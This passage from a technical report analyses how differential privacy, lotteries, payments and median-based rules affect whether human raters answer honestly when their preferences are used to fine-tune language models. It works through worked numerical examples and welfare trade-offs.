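| Cho and Sun | one comparison | 2 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |
| *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* | one comparison | 4 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
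| Zhang and colleagues | all of a rater's labels | 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues | all of a rater's labels | 8 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Researchers who train language models privately often accept an ε of 8, which gives almost no incentive guarantee. Cho and Sun's ε of 0.5 is strict by the standards of private machine learning, but it also gives almost no incentive guarantee once a rater supplies ten comparisons. In the summarisation experiment, private training did better than skipping preference training only when ε was 8.

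These caps depend only on ε and δ, and a developer who knows exactly how the noise is added can sometimes prove a lower cap. Suppose training adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to a number that a rater can shift by at most D. Her lie can change the probability of any outcome by at most 2Φ(D/(2s)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With the least noise that satisfies the privacy definition at δ = 0.00001, this cap is about 0.11 at ε = 1, 0.28 at ε = 3 and 0.60 at ε = 8, far below the caps in the table.

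The difference arises because ε has to cover rare outcomes whose probabilities change by a large factor, while a rater's expected utility depends mostly on common outcomes. Training in many small noisy steps behaves approximately like one such addition of noise, so rater-level training by plain noisy gradient descent may discourage lying more than its ε suggests. The lower figures do not directly apply to AUP-RLHF, because its batch test and outlier removal also depend on a rater's answers. Developers making claims about honesty should therefore publish the noise level and batch sizes along with ε.

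### Corrupted labels and strategic lies

Cho and Sun and Zhang and colleagues trained on fixed preference labels, so nobody could choose an answer based on the training rule. Their results show how accuracy changes with noise, but not whether noise makes people answer honestly.

The closest evidence comes from tests with corrupted labels, in which a researcher flips or replaces some of the labels and measures how much worse the trained model becomes. Private training should reduce the damage from a few bad labels, because clipping limits how far each one can move the model. It protects much less against many labels that all push the same way. Weng and colleagues also proved that noise added before the trainer sees the answers can amplify corruption that happens after the noise is added.

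Random errors, sabotage and self-interested lies can have quite different effects even when they involve the same number of raters. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a terse answer with a long one, and 600 prefer the terse answer while 400 prefer the long one, all by a reward margin of 1. If everyone is honest, the terse answer should win about 54.6 per cent of the comparisons. Now suppose that 100 of the raters give unreliable answers.

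- If those 100 answers are flipped at random, the terse answer's share falls to 53.7 per cent.
- If a saboteur takes over 100 raters who prefer the terse answer and makes them all pick the long one, the share falls to 47.3 per cent and the long answer wins.
- If 100 raters who prefer the long answer exaggerate by always picking it, the share falls to 51.9 per cent.

The exaggerating raters do less damage than the saboteur because most of them would have picked the long answer anyway. A test with random flips would underestimate their effect, and a test with worst-case sabotage would overestimate it.

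Self-interested raters may stop lying when more noise makes it pointless, but a researcher who corrupts 10 per cent of the labels does so at every ε. Added noise can therefore seem only harmful in a corruption test, even at a level at which real raters would have been honest.

A corruption test measures how much the developer or the group loses, whereas a test of incentives has to measure how much better off the liar is, by her own true preferences, than if she had answered honestly. A lie that badly hurts everyone, including the liar, would count as a serious failure in the first test but would not count as tempting in the second.

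An experiment on incentives could give simulated raters known preferences, train the model many times with one rater's honest answers and many times with her best available lie, and compare her average utility. If her utility varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a gain of 0.05 at two standard errors would take about 130 runs with each set of answers. A finding that the gain was small would cover only the lies the researcher thought of trying, while the privacy theorem covers every lie.

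## Why raters may still lie, and how to make honesty strictly better

A small cap on the gain from lying does not make honesty the best choice. A rater who cares only about the policy will tell a lie that gains her 0.002. Privacy also limits what she can lose by lying, because the theorem's bound applies to any two reports, whichever is true. Telling the truth therefore gains her at most τ over lying, answering at random or copying someone else's answers.

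Nissim and colleagues object that under McSherry and Talwar's approach, the true report may have no special advantage, because every report is nearly optimal. They also show that one particular lie can be strictly best whatever other people report, and that the result can be poor if everyone tells it.

### When exaggeration always pays

Their example is a seller of software who must charge every buyer either £5 or £10. Each buyer values the software at slightly more than one of those prices. The seller asks for valuations and draws a price with the exponential mechanism, scoring each price by the revenue it would earn if the reports were true. A buyer who would pay £10 can report £5 instead. This lowers the score of £10 but doesn't change the score of £5, because she counts as a buyer at £5 either way. Her lie makes the lower price more likely, whatever the others report. If every buyer would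 pay £10 but reports £5, the seller almost certainly charges £5 and earns half of what it could have.

The same thing can happen when raters choose a policy. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters value policy A at 0.6 and policy B at 0.4, while the other 400 value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone is honest, average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. At ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism gives each policy a weight of exp(50q), where q is its average reported utility, so it is about 1.2 million times as likely to choose B as A.

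Any of the 600 can help A by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B. This multiplies A's odds by e^0.04, which raises its probability by at most 0.01. She values A only 0.2 more than B, so she gains at most 0.002, and she gains that much only when the two policies are nearly tied. If everyone else is honest, she gains less than a hundred-millionth. But the gain is always above zero, so she does better by exaggerating than by telling the truth.

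If all 600 exaggerate, the reported averages become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A is then about 22,000 times as likely as B, and welfare falls from 0.64 to 0.36. Only 350 raters need to exaggerate to make the two policies equally likely. They don't have to coordinate, because each has her own reason to exaggerate.

The 600 get a policy they prefer, but this harms the other 400, who already report 0 and 1 and so cannot exaggerate in response. Once everyone reports 0 or 1, the mechanism is a noisy majority vote and can no longer distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.

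With more than two policies, a rater's best report still consists of zeros and ones. Giving a policy more weight raises her expected utility if she values that policy more than the average she expects from the draw, and lowers it if she values it less. She should therefore report 1 for every policy above that average and 0 for the rest. To do this well, she needs some idea of what the other raters will report, which she did not need with only two policies.

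*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that exaggeration can also benefit raters in a common form of fine-tuning. In its model, groups of users report reward models, and the developer maximises total reported reward minus a penalty, such as the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model. A group that likes some responses more than others, but gives all of them a reward above zero, can always gain by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. If that reward is already zero, the group needs a different lie, and Sun and colleagues argue that a beneficial one usually exists.

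### A cost of lying that exceeds the cap

Honesty becomes strictly better if the act of lying lowers a rater's utility by more than τ. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (Leung and Lui, 2012) gives two reasons to expect such a loss. Telling the truth is simple, whereas working out a beneficial lie can take effort. People may also feel bad about lying.

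Not every rater needs to have a high cost. Suppose the costs of the 600 raters in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. Only about 60 of them have a cost below 0.002, the most a rater could gain by exaggerating. Even if all 60 exaggerate, B is still more than 100,000 times as likely as A.

The argument is weaker when a rater has a lot at stake, because τ is a fraction of that stake. If the difference between the best and worst policies is worth £20 to a contract worker, a τ of 0.025 amounts to 50p. For a company that would sell £1 million more if the model recommended its product, the same τ is £25,000, enough to fund substantial research into which lie would work best.

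Exaggeration also takes little effort, and it may not feel much like lying to someone who prefers A. Asking for comparisons instead of numerical ratings may help. An honest rater can pick the response she likes better as she reads. To exaggerate, she has to decide in advance what she wants the model to do, then overrule her reaction whenever it conflicts with that goal.

A developer could further discourage lying by checking some answers and penalising raters caught lying. Leung and Lui show that a mechanism can be made exactly truthful if it can verify the reports of a small number of people. If a developer checks 1 per cent of raters, the penalty has to be more than 100τ. With τ = 0.025, that is more than £50 for the contract worker with £20 at stake. But Leung and Lui have in mind facts such as income, age or address. A developer can check whether a rater missed a factual error in a response,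 but not whether she really prefers terse answers.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) also depends on questions with a correct answer. Workers compare statements about, for example, traffic on a particular road. The platform later checks their answers against official data, such as readings from sensors in the road surface, and gives accurate workers more weight in future rounds. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honest feedback optimal without payments. The reward is influence, so the incentive would be much weaker under a privacy guarantee that kept every worker's influence small.

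### Holding people to their own reports

Nissim and colleagues propose a way to punish lies without detecting them. It applies when people must respond to the outcome, as when a city builds new schools and each family then chooses one. The organiser can sometimes make that choice for them, based on what they reported.

They illustrate the idea with a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. In a version with language models, a developer can afford to run two of three models, and each user uses whichever of the two she prefers. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice 0.5 and her last choice 0. If the developer keeps the two models with the highest total ratings, a user may gain by lying. Suppose her last choice is so popular that the developer is certain to keep it. She then improves her favourite's chance of taking the other place by ranking her second choice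 last.

The remedy is to choose at random between two procedures. With probability 1 − q, the developer chooses a pair of models with the exponential mechanism and lets users pick freely between them. With probability q, the developer draws a pair at random, without using the reports, and gives each user whichever of the two she ranked higher. A lie cannot change which pair is drawn, but if the pair is a user's second and last choices and she reversed them in her report, she gets her last choice and loses 0.5.

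Two numbers describe how strongly the random draw punishes lies.

- γ is the smallest loss from any lie, when the draw produces the outcome that punishes that lie most. In this example, every false ranking reverses the order of at least two models, and any two models differ in value by at least 0.5, so γ = 0.5.
- p is the lowest probability that the draw gives to any of the outcomes needed to punish lies. With three equally likely pairs, p = 1/3.

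When the developer uses the random draw, a lie costs at least pγ on average. When it uses the exponential mechanism, privacy keeps the gain from lying below 2ε. Honesty is therefore strictly best if

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε.

For the three models, this means that q must be at least 12ε, or 1.2 per cent at ε = 0.001.

The random draw would not be enough without privacy. Nissim and colleagues give the example of n buyers who each value a product at either 1/n or slightly more than 1, and a seller who nearly always charges the price that earns the most. If all the buyers report 1/n, the price is 1/n, but a buyer with the higher valuation who told the truth would raise it to 1 and lose almost all her gain from the purchase. A small chance of being punished for lying can't outweigh that loss. Privacy makes the punishment effective by limiting how much any single report can change the outcome.

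The lottery lowers welfare, because the developer sometimes ignores what people want. With k raters and N options, Nissim and colleagues' proof limits the expected loss to

2ε/(pγ) + (4/(kε)) ln(kεN/2).

The first term is the probability of the random draw, which could lose up to the full range of utility. The second bounds the loss from the exponential mechanism. With pγ = 0.05, 100 options, ε = 0.001 and a million raters, the total loss is at most about 0.08. With 10,000 raters and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.74, and the developer ignores the reports 40 per cent of the time.

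Two results derived earlier for the exponential mechanism improve these bounds. First, by the argument about odds, a rater gains at most about ε/4 by lying, so q can be an eighth as large. Second, the mechanism's expected welfare loss is at most (2/(kε)) ln N. The table compares the two versions, with pγ = 0.05 and 100 options.

| Raters | ε | q, using 2ε | Loss bound from Nissim and colleagues | q, using ε/4 | Improved loss bound |
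|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 40% | 0.74 | 5% | 0.14 |

The lottery still needs many raters. With 1,000, the improved bound is about 0.43 even at the best value of ε. The lottery also needs a carefully designed random draw. If the developer drew uniformly from 100 options, p would be only 0.01, so pγ would be at most a fifth of the value assumed in the table.

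### Users, paid raters and exaggerators

The lottery works best when each user gets a personal model or a personal choice of models. If a developer already uses people's feedback to decide which of several models answers them, a user who lies about her preferences risks getting a model she doesn't want. Pai and Roth describe a similar rule for auctions, in which a buyer must buy whenever the price is at or below the value she reported. Telling the truth is then still only approximately optimal for the buyer, but many lies would leave her worse off.

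The developer also has to be able to enforce the assignment. A user who can change a setting, open a second account or switch to a competitor's product loses little by being given the wrong model.

Paid raters are a worse fit. A contract worker who never uses the model loses nothing if the developer assigns her the wrong one, and the same is true of a campaigner who cares about what the model tells other people. For both, γ is zero, so no value of q makes honesty strictly better.

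The lottery also doesn't deter the exaggeration in the example with policies A and B. The developer picks A for the rater whether she reports 0.6 and 0.4 or 1 and 0. To punish exaggeration, the random draw has to include choices where the better option depends on how strongly she prefers A. One such choice is between B for certain and a gamble with an even chance of A or no model. If having no model is worth 0 to her, the gamble is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.4, so she would rather have B. But if she has reported 1 and 0, the developer gives her the gamble and she loses 0.1.

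Small exaggerations are harder to punish because they hurt the rater little even when the draw produces the right choice. In Nissim and colleagues' pricing application, γ is 1/m when the possible prices are spaced 1/m apart. A developer who lets raters report utilities in hundredths could therefore expect a γ of about 0.01. Coarser reports would make the punishment stronger, but the developer would learn less about how strongly people feel.

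Another difficulty is that people's picks vary randomly. Under the BTL model, a user who prefers one response by a margin of 0.2 picks it only about 55 per cent of the time. If the developer assigns models based on a few such picks, honest users will often get the wrong model. A user could avoid this by exaggerating her preference and always picking the response she prefers.

### Charging raters for their influence

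Payments can deter exaggeration directly. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, add a charge to the exponential mechanism that makes honesty exactly optimal, for any list of options and any preferences over them. Let P be the probabilities with which the mechanism draws each policy, and P₋ᵢ the probabilities it would have used without rater i's report. Their formula for her charge simplifies to

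(2/ε) × KL(P, P₋ᵢ).

The further her report moves the probabilities, the more she pays.

To see why this works, recall that the exponential mechanism maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty. If it starts from equal probabilities, that is the same as maximising

expected total reported utility + (2/ε) × entropy,

where entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. After paying the charge, rater i is left with this same quantity, calculated with her true utility, minus an amount that depends only on the other raters' reports. If she is honest, the mechanism therefore chooses the best possible probabilities for her. If she lies, it maximises something else. Pai and Roth suggest thinking of entropy as the preference of one extra participant, which makes the charge an ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment.

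Suppose the other raters' reports leave policies A and B exactly tied, with ε = 0.1. A rater who honestly reports 0.6 and 0.4 pays 0.00025. If she reports 1 and 0 instead, she pays 0.00625. The lie gains her 0.002 through the choice of policy but raises her charge by 0.006. If her full range of utility is worth £100, she pays 2.5p for the honest report and 62.5p for the exaggerated one.

The charge under this formula is at most ε/16, so a developer who employs raters could deduct it from a fixed fee. The fee doesn't depend on the raters' answers, so it doesn't affect their incentives.

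Huang and Kannan's result also covers a version of the mechanism that starts from unequal probabilities. If those are the reference policy's probabilities and the reward is the sum of the raters' reported utilities, the mechanism has the same objective as KL-regularised RLHF. In principle, then, a developer could keep its training method and make honesty exactly optimal by adding charges. But each rater's charge depends on the policy that the developer would have trained without her feedback, so 1,000 raters would require 1,000 extra training runs or a reliable approximation. The calculation is easy when the developer is choosing from a few hundred finished policies.

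Sun and colleagues develop payments for fine-tuning. In their setting, a provider trains one model for several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals, and divides the cost among them. They extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment and prove that it makes honest reporting optimal, including reports of group size. They also show that honesty remains approximately optimal when preferences are measured with small errors. In their experiments with language models, some lies were profitable without payments, and the payments encouraged honesty.

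These customers expect to pay for a service, so charging them is less awkward than charging employees. Hao and Duan note that most such payment schemes cover only preferences reported once, but people who give feedback repeatedly can lie in one round to gain influence in later ones. They also consider it costly to settle a payment with each mobile user for each query.

Measuring utility in money also has the drawback of favouring richer raters. A rater who would pay £1,000 for her preferred policy counts 100 times as much as one who would pay £10, even if the second would pay less only because she has less money. The developer can limit this by capping reports, but Huang and Kannan's guarantee doesn't cover a rater whose true valuation exceeds the cap.

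The charges can also reveal other people's reports, because each charge depends on how much that rater changed the outcome. Huang and Kannan suggest adding Laplace noise to the charges. Since no charge exceeds ε/16, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 is enough to make one rater's charge ε-private with respect to another rater's report. At ε = 0.1, that standard deviation is 14 times the largest possible charge. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change the incentives of risk-neutral raters, but few people would want their pay to depend mainly on a random number. A developer who only wants honesty can leave the noise out.

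### When the developer fits one reward model

The argument for these charges requires the mechanism to maximise the raters' total reported utility, apart from the entropy or KL term. Fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons is a form of regression and does not maximise that total. The best fit can rank the option with lower welfare first, as the earlier example with two mild preferences and one strong one showed. Charging a rater for her effect on other people's welfare would then no longer give her the same objective as the training procedure.

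A payment rule for private regression therefore has to reward accurate data more directly. One possibility is to fit a model to the other raters' answers and pay a rater when her picks agree with its predictions. She can't raise her pay by distorting the model, since her own answers aren't used to fit it, but she can still raise her pay by giving the answer the model predicts instead of the one she prefers.

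Privacy leaves raters nearly indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a small bonus of this kind can sway them. Suppose a rater has £100 at stake in the choice of policy, τ is 0.025, and she makes 50 comparisons. Changing all her answers can gain or lose her at most £2.50 through the policy, an average of 5p per comparison. A bonus of 10p for each answer that agrees with the majority would outweigh that, giving her a clear reason to lie if she holds a minority view.

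### Why a rater with little influence may not try

The same figures show why raters may not think hard about their answers. If a careful comparison takes a minute longer than a careless one, and the rater values her time at £12 an hour, the extra care costs her 20p per comparison. The resulting improvement in the policy is worth at most 5p per comparison to her on average. She will do better answering at random, unless she enjoys the work or someone pays her to do it well.

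Large groups have this problem even without privacy, because one rater among thousands seldom changes the result. A strict rater-level privacy guarantee keeps every rater's influence small, even that of an expert whose answers would otherwise have decided how the model handles an unusual topic.

Huang and Kannan's charges make a truthful report better than any other for a rater who already knows what she prefers, but they give her little reason to find out. In the example with a tie between A and B, an honest rater is only 0.00025 better off than one who reports nothing, or 2.5p if she has £100 at stake.

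In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model an annotator who chooses both how hard to work and what to report, with assumptions about her preferences that match those of reward modelling. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have. Two concern honest reporting and competition in effort. The third, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, concerns a weakness of paying for agreement, which is that raters can all agree without reading anything, for example by always picking the first response. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three properties, but they have not yet done so.

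A developer who wants both effort and honesty may therefore need to pay for effort regardless of whose preferences the answers support. For example, the developer could include questions with known answers, such as pairs in which one response ignores the prompt, and pay raters for answering them correctly. This shows whether a rater is reading the responses, but not whether she is honest about matters of taste.

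### Raters who want to hide their preferences

Some raters may lie to keep their answers from revealing their religion, politics or health. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) points out that exact strategyproofness may not prevent this. A strategyproof rule only guarantees that lying is no better than telling the truth. If the two are equally good, a slight wish for privacy can be enough to make someone lie. Differential privacy reduces how much an answer reveals, but it also reduces the benefit of answering honestly.

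To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to include the harm of lost privacy in a person's utility. Xiao, who did this first, measured the harm by how much information the outcome carries about a person's true preference. Pai and Roth recount an objection to this measure by Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky. In the example, people are embarrassed about whether they prefer rye or wheat bread, and half prefer each. By Xiao's measure, someone who asks for her favourite reveals her preference completely, while someone who asks at random reveals nothing. But an observer who doesn't know which of them is choosing at random sees the same thing in both cases: a person eating one of two equally common sandwiches. The measure therefore predicts that people will give up the bread they like for protection that doesn't change what anyone can see.

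Chen and colleagues assume that a person loses little privacy from the outcome that occurs if that outcome would have been about equally likely whatever she had reported. In Pai and Roth's version, the loss from any outcome is at most ε when the mechanism is ε-private.

To choose between two policies, Chen and colleagues use a majority vote with random noise added to the count. With the noise and everyone else's votes fixed, a rater who votes against her preference may not change the result, in which case she gets the same policy and the same harm from lost privacy as if she had voted honestly. If she does change it, she gets the policy she likes less. Her harm from lost privacy can differ between the two results by at most 2ε, so honesty is better whenever she values one policy more than 2ε above the other. In the earlier example, the 600 raters with a difference of 0.2 would vote honestly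 if ε were below 0.1.

This argument works even if her vote is very unlikely to matter, because honesty benefits her in exactly the same cases where lying might protect her privacy. Chen and colleagues conclude that ε only has to be small enough for people's preferences to outweigh their loss of privacy. If raters care much more about the policy than about privacy, ε can be fairly large.

A vote, however, records only which policy a rater prefers. In the example, A wins by 600 votes to 400 and welfare is 0.36, just as when everyone exaggerates. Chen and colleagues also design a mechanism for choices in which the strength of preferences matters. It needs payments, and these must not reveal too much.

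Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky make a weaker assumption, that a person's harm from losing privacy is at most ε times a number that reflects how much she cares about it. Their mechanisms then reward honesty directly, much as the lottery does. In one example, a poll asks which of two magazines is more popular, and each person receives a copy of the one she votes for, so if she lies she gives up a magazine she wants. Pai and Roth report that this approach can make honesty the best choice for almost everyone, even if a few people care about privacy without limit. Like the lottery, it requires something that the raters themselves will use.

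Chen and colleagues assume that a trusted party collects the reports, so people worry only about what the outcome reveals. A rater who fears the developer itself would need the local model of privacy.

The developer could also pay raters for their loss of privacy. Pai and Roth explain that a flat fee may distort the data because it attracts the people who care least about privacy, and their preferences may differ from everyone else's. Asking each person to name a price can also reveal private information. For example, someone who demands a large sum to rate conversations about HIV may have a personal reason. Pai and Roth report that if people consider their price as sensitive as their answers, no scheme that asks for prices directly and leaves every participant at least as well off can produce a useful estimate. This work on buying data also assumes that people can lie about their price but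 not about the data, whereas a rater can lie about both.

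## Choosing the amount of noise, and how the result compares with other rules

Lowering ε reduces what raters can gain by lying, but it also means the developer follows their preferences less closely. Nissim and colleagues criticise McSherry and Talwar for offering no way to set ε or to analyse these opposing effects. For the exponential mechanism, a developer can plot one effect against the other using the formulas derived earlier.

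### The trade-off curve

By the general privacy cap, the most a rater can gain by lying, τ, is about ε/2 when ε is small. With probability at least 1 − β, the welfare lost to randomness is at most (2/(kε)) ln(N/β), where N is the number of candidate policies. Multiplying the two cancels ε:

τ × (bound on welfare loss) ≈ ln(N/β)/k.

With 100 policies and β = 0.05, the logarithm is about 7.6. If the developer wants τ to be 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.15 with 1,000 raters and 0.015 with 10,000.

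The argument about odds lowered the cap for this mechanism to about ε/4, which halves the product. The developer can then use an ε of 0.2 instead of 0.1 for the same τ, which reduces the loss bounds to 0.076 and 0.0076. The table uses this lower cap.

| Most a rater can gain (τ) | Loss bound, 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 1 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.076 | 0.0076 |
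| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |

As the developer recruits more raters, τ and the loss can both shrink towards zero if ε shrinks more slowly than 1/k. For example, if ε = 1/√k, then with 10,000 raters τ is 0.0025 and the loss bound is 0.15. With a million raters, both are ten times smaller.

If ε shrinks as fast as 1/k, no private rule can work well. Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and either every rater values A at 1 and B at 0, or every rater has the opposite preference. Switching all k raters changes the probability of choosing A by a factor of at most e^(kε), which is e when ε = 1/k. If the rule picks the wrong policy with probability x in each case, then 1 − x is at most e·x, so x is at least about 0.27 however many raters there are.

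### The same trade-off in noisy training

Similarly, in published error bounds for noisy training at the rater level, the error from the added noise is inversely proportional to both ε and the number of raters. Halving τ therefore roughly doubles this error, and doubling the number of raters offsets the increase. In Cho and Sun's method, which measures loss after a KL penalty, the effects are squared, so halving τ quadruples the loss from noise and doubling the number of raters cuts it to a quarter.

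A developer can't use these bounds to choose ε, because the bounds leave out numerical factors and the effects of reward margins and coverage, and the true dependence on d is often unknown. The developer would have to train at several noise levels and measure the results.

The constant is easier to find for the simpler method of averaging a separate fit for each rater and adding normally distributed noise. Combining the cap for normally distributed noise with the earlier bound on welfare loss gives

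τ × (typical bound on loss from noise) ≈ 0.8√d/k.

The bounds below are this report's own calculations, not published results. With 100 features and τ = 0.05, the loss from noise is at most about 0.16 for 1,000 raters and 0.016 for 10,000. With 10,000 features, these bounds are ten times as large. Errors in the separate fits add to this loss.

### Raters who lie anyway

The curve assumes that everyone is honest. If a fraction f of raters misreport despite the small gain, every policy's reported welfare can be wrong by up to f, which can add 2f to the loss. For the exponential mechanism, the bound becomes

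ln(N/β)/(2kτ) + 2f.

The same 2f applies to the noisy average of separate fits, because each liar can move that average by at most 2B/k.

A developer who lowers τ increases the first term but may reduce f, so the best choice depends on how people respond to small gains. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters would consider lying and the other 800 are always honest. The table shows the total loss bound for three ways the 200 might behave, assuming each believes she could gain the full τ.

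| τ | Loss if nobody lies | They lie only for more than 0.05 | Their costs of lying are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 | They lie for any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If the 200 people giving feedback ignore gains from lying of up to 0.05, the developer should set τ at 0.05. If the gain needed to make them lie varies from person to person, the best τ is slightly lower, about 0.044. If they lie for any gain at all, adding noise only makes the policy worse, so the developer should use as little as possible.

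The best τ also depends on the number of raters. With 10,000 raters and the same share of potential liars and spread of costs, the best τ falls to about 0.014, and the total loss bound falls from 0.17 to 0.055.

The 2f term allows for the worst case of exaggeration, in which a rater reports 0 for a policy she values at 1, and 1 for a policy she values at 0. This changes the gap between the two by 2. The raters in the earlier example, who valued policy A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 but reported 1 and 0, changed it by only 0.8.

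Privacy also stops lying from spreading. The cap holds whatever the other raters report, so a rater whose aversion to lying exceeds τ has no reason to lie even if she expects everyone else to. The developer can therefore estimate f from individual raters' aversion to lying, without predicting what raters believe about one another. The developer could estimate this aversion by paying volunteers according to which policy wins, varying ε between groups, and counting the false reports.

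Nissim and colleagues add the lottery described earlier, which makes honesty strictly best when its conditions hold, so they don't need to estimate f. With a well-chosen ε, the total loss is of order √(ln k/k).

### What exact strategyproofness costs

A developer might prefer a strategyproof rule, under which raters can never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's welfare. With 1,000 raters, the worst-case loss is at least 99.9 per cent.

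The proof treats reward learning on a single prompt as an election in which each possible response is a candidate. Each response has its own feature, so raters can rank the responses in any order. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof learner is then also a strategyproof voting rule.

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance and can elect at least three candidates must always elect one particular voter's favourite. The learner must be able to choose at least three responses, because otherwise the raters could all agree on two favourites that it never chooses, and it would lose almost all the possible welfare. A strategyproof learner that doesn't use chance must therefore always choose one particular rater's favourite, whatever the others want. If her favourite is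 everyone else's last choice and her second choice is everyone else's favourite, the learner still picks her favourite, with welfare of about 1/k, when her second choice would have given almost 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to rules that use chance. For instance, if each of 1,000 raters has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, following a randomly drawn rater does just as badly, because it always picks an option with welfare of about 0.001 when the shared second choice has almost 1.

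In that case, the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 gives the shared second choice about e^50 times the weight of any other response, so the developer is practically certain to draw it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which applies only when τ is exactly zero. The mechanism allows a rater to gain up to 0.025 by lying, and that small allowance avoids the loss only with enough raters. At τ = 0.05 and with 100 policies, the mechanism's loss bound falls below 0.5 only when there are more than about 150 raters.

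The worst-case loss depends on the utility scale. Here each rater's utility runs from about 0 to 1 over the available responses. On the earlier scale based on B and L, which allows for rewards that no response in this example receives, the same loss would be about 0.35, and it still would not shrink as the developer added raters.

The impossibility result also assumes that raters can rank the responses in any order. With only two candidate policies, a majority vote is exactly strategyproof. But it can lose almost half the range of utility if 51 per cent of raters slightly prefer one policy and 49 per cent strongly prefer the other.

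### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule of their own, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). It works as follows.

1. Fit a separate parameter θᵢ to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each fit, find the set of parameters that are reasonably consistent with that rater's comparisons.
3. Pick one parameter from each rater's set and take the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
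4. Choose the policy whose average reward is highest under the least favourable median in that set.

The analysis assumes that the developer can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently. If the features are length and politeness, for example, the policy can be polite or rude whether its responses are short or long. With exact estimates, the best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so the rule amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more politeness already has a positive weight on it, and reporting a larger one can't move the median from negative to positive.

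If the developer can't adjust the features independently, exaggeration can pay. Suppose the choice is between a brief policy and a polite one, and the developer picks the feature with the larger median weight. Three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Brevity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 |
| Beth | 3 | 6 |
| Cara | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |

The developer chooses the polite policy. Ann prefers the brief one, so she reports a weight of 8 for brevity. The median for brevity rises to 7, and the developer switches to the brief policy.

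Even when the features are independent, the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer estimates each θᵢ from noisy comparisons. The guarantee in the NeurIPS version is also conditional on "appropriate policy coverage assumptions". With d features and m comparisons per rater, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound a rater's gain by a term of order κ√(d/m), where κ is large if her comparisons barely test features on which policies differ. Ignoring constants and with κ = 1, ten features require 4,000 comparisons per rater to bring the bound down to 0.05, however many raters there are.

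With good coverage, the welfare loss is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/m).

The second term grows with the number of raters. With ten features and 1,000 raters, each rater would need to make about a billion comparisons to reduce it to 0.1, again ignoring constants. The rule may do much better in practice, since the factor of k comes from how the proof handles medians over sets of possible parameters. Kleine Buening and colleagues' lower bound for any method is only of order √(d/m).

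The √(d/k) term holds only if the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as k grows. That assumption is reasonable if preferences are symmetric around the average, but not if they are skewed. In the earlier example of two raters who mildly prefer terse answers and one who strongly prefers long ones, the average favours long answers but the median favours terse ones, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not change that.

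### Following a random rater

Another option is to draw one rater at random and train the policy for her alone. A rater's report matters only if the developer draws her, and then honesty gets her the policy she likes best. The rule is therefore exactly strategyproof if the developer learns her preferences without error.

If the developer has only a limited number of noisy comparisons, she could gain by exaggerating to make her preferences clearer, but she would gain at most 1/k, the cap given earlier for this rule.

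*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can use this rule without giving everyone a model trained for one person. Drawing a new rater for each question, and answering as she would, gives each rater the same expected utility as training the model for one randomly drawn rater. If rewards are linear and each question is a choice between two responses, a single model can match those utilities exactly or as closely as the developer likes. If there were only one question, and 60 per cent of raters preferred the terse answer, that model would give the terse answer 60 per cent of the time.

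They also find that ordinary RLHF behaves like this rule if the model chooses between responses with the probabilities from the pooled BTL fit, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one, and faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The method is strategyproof if every rater always picks the response she prefers. If raters' picks are random, as the BTL model assumes, each rater can always gain by exaggerating, but by at most 1/k of her range of utility when all raters have equal weight.

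A random draw does badly when raters disagree sharply. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the possible improvement in welfare over choosing between responses by coin toss. In their example, a small group strongly prefers one response while most people weakly prefer the other. They also prove that the loss is small when individual preferences are close to the group's average.

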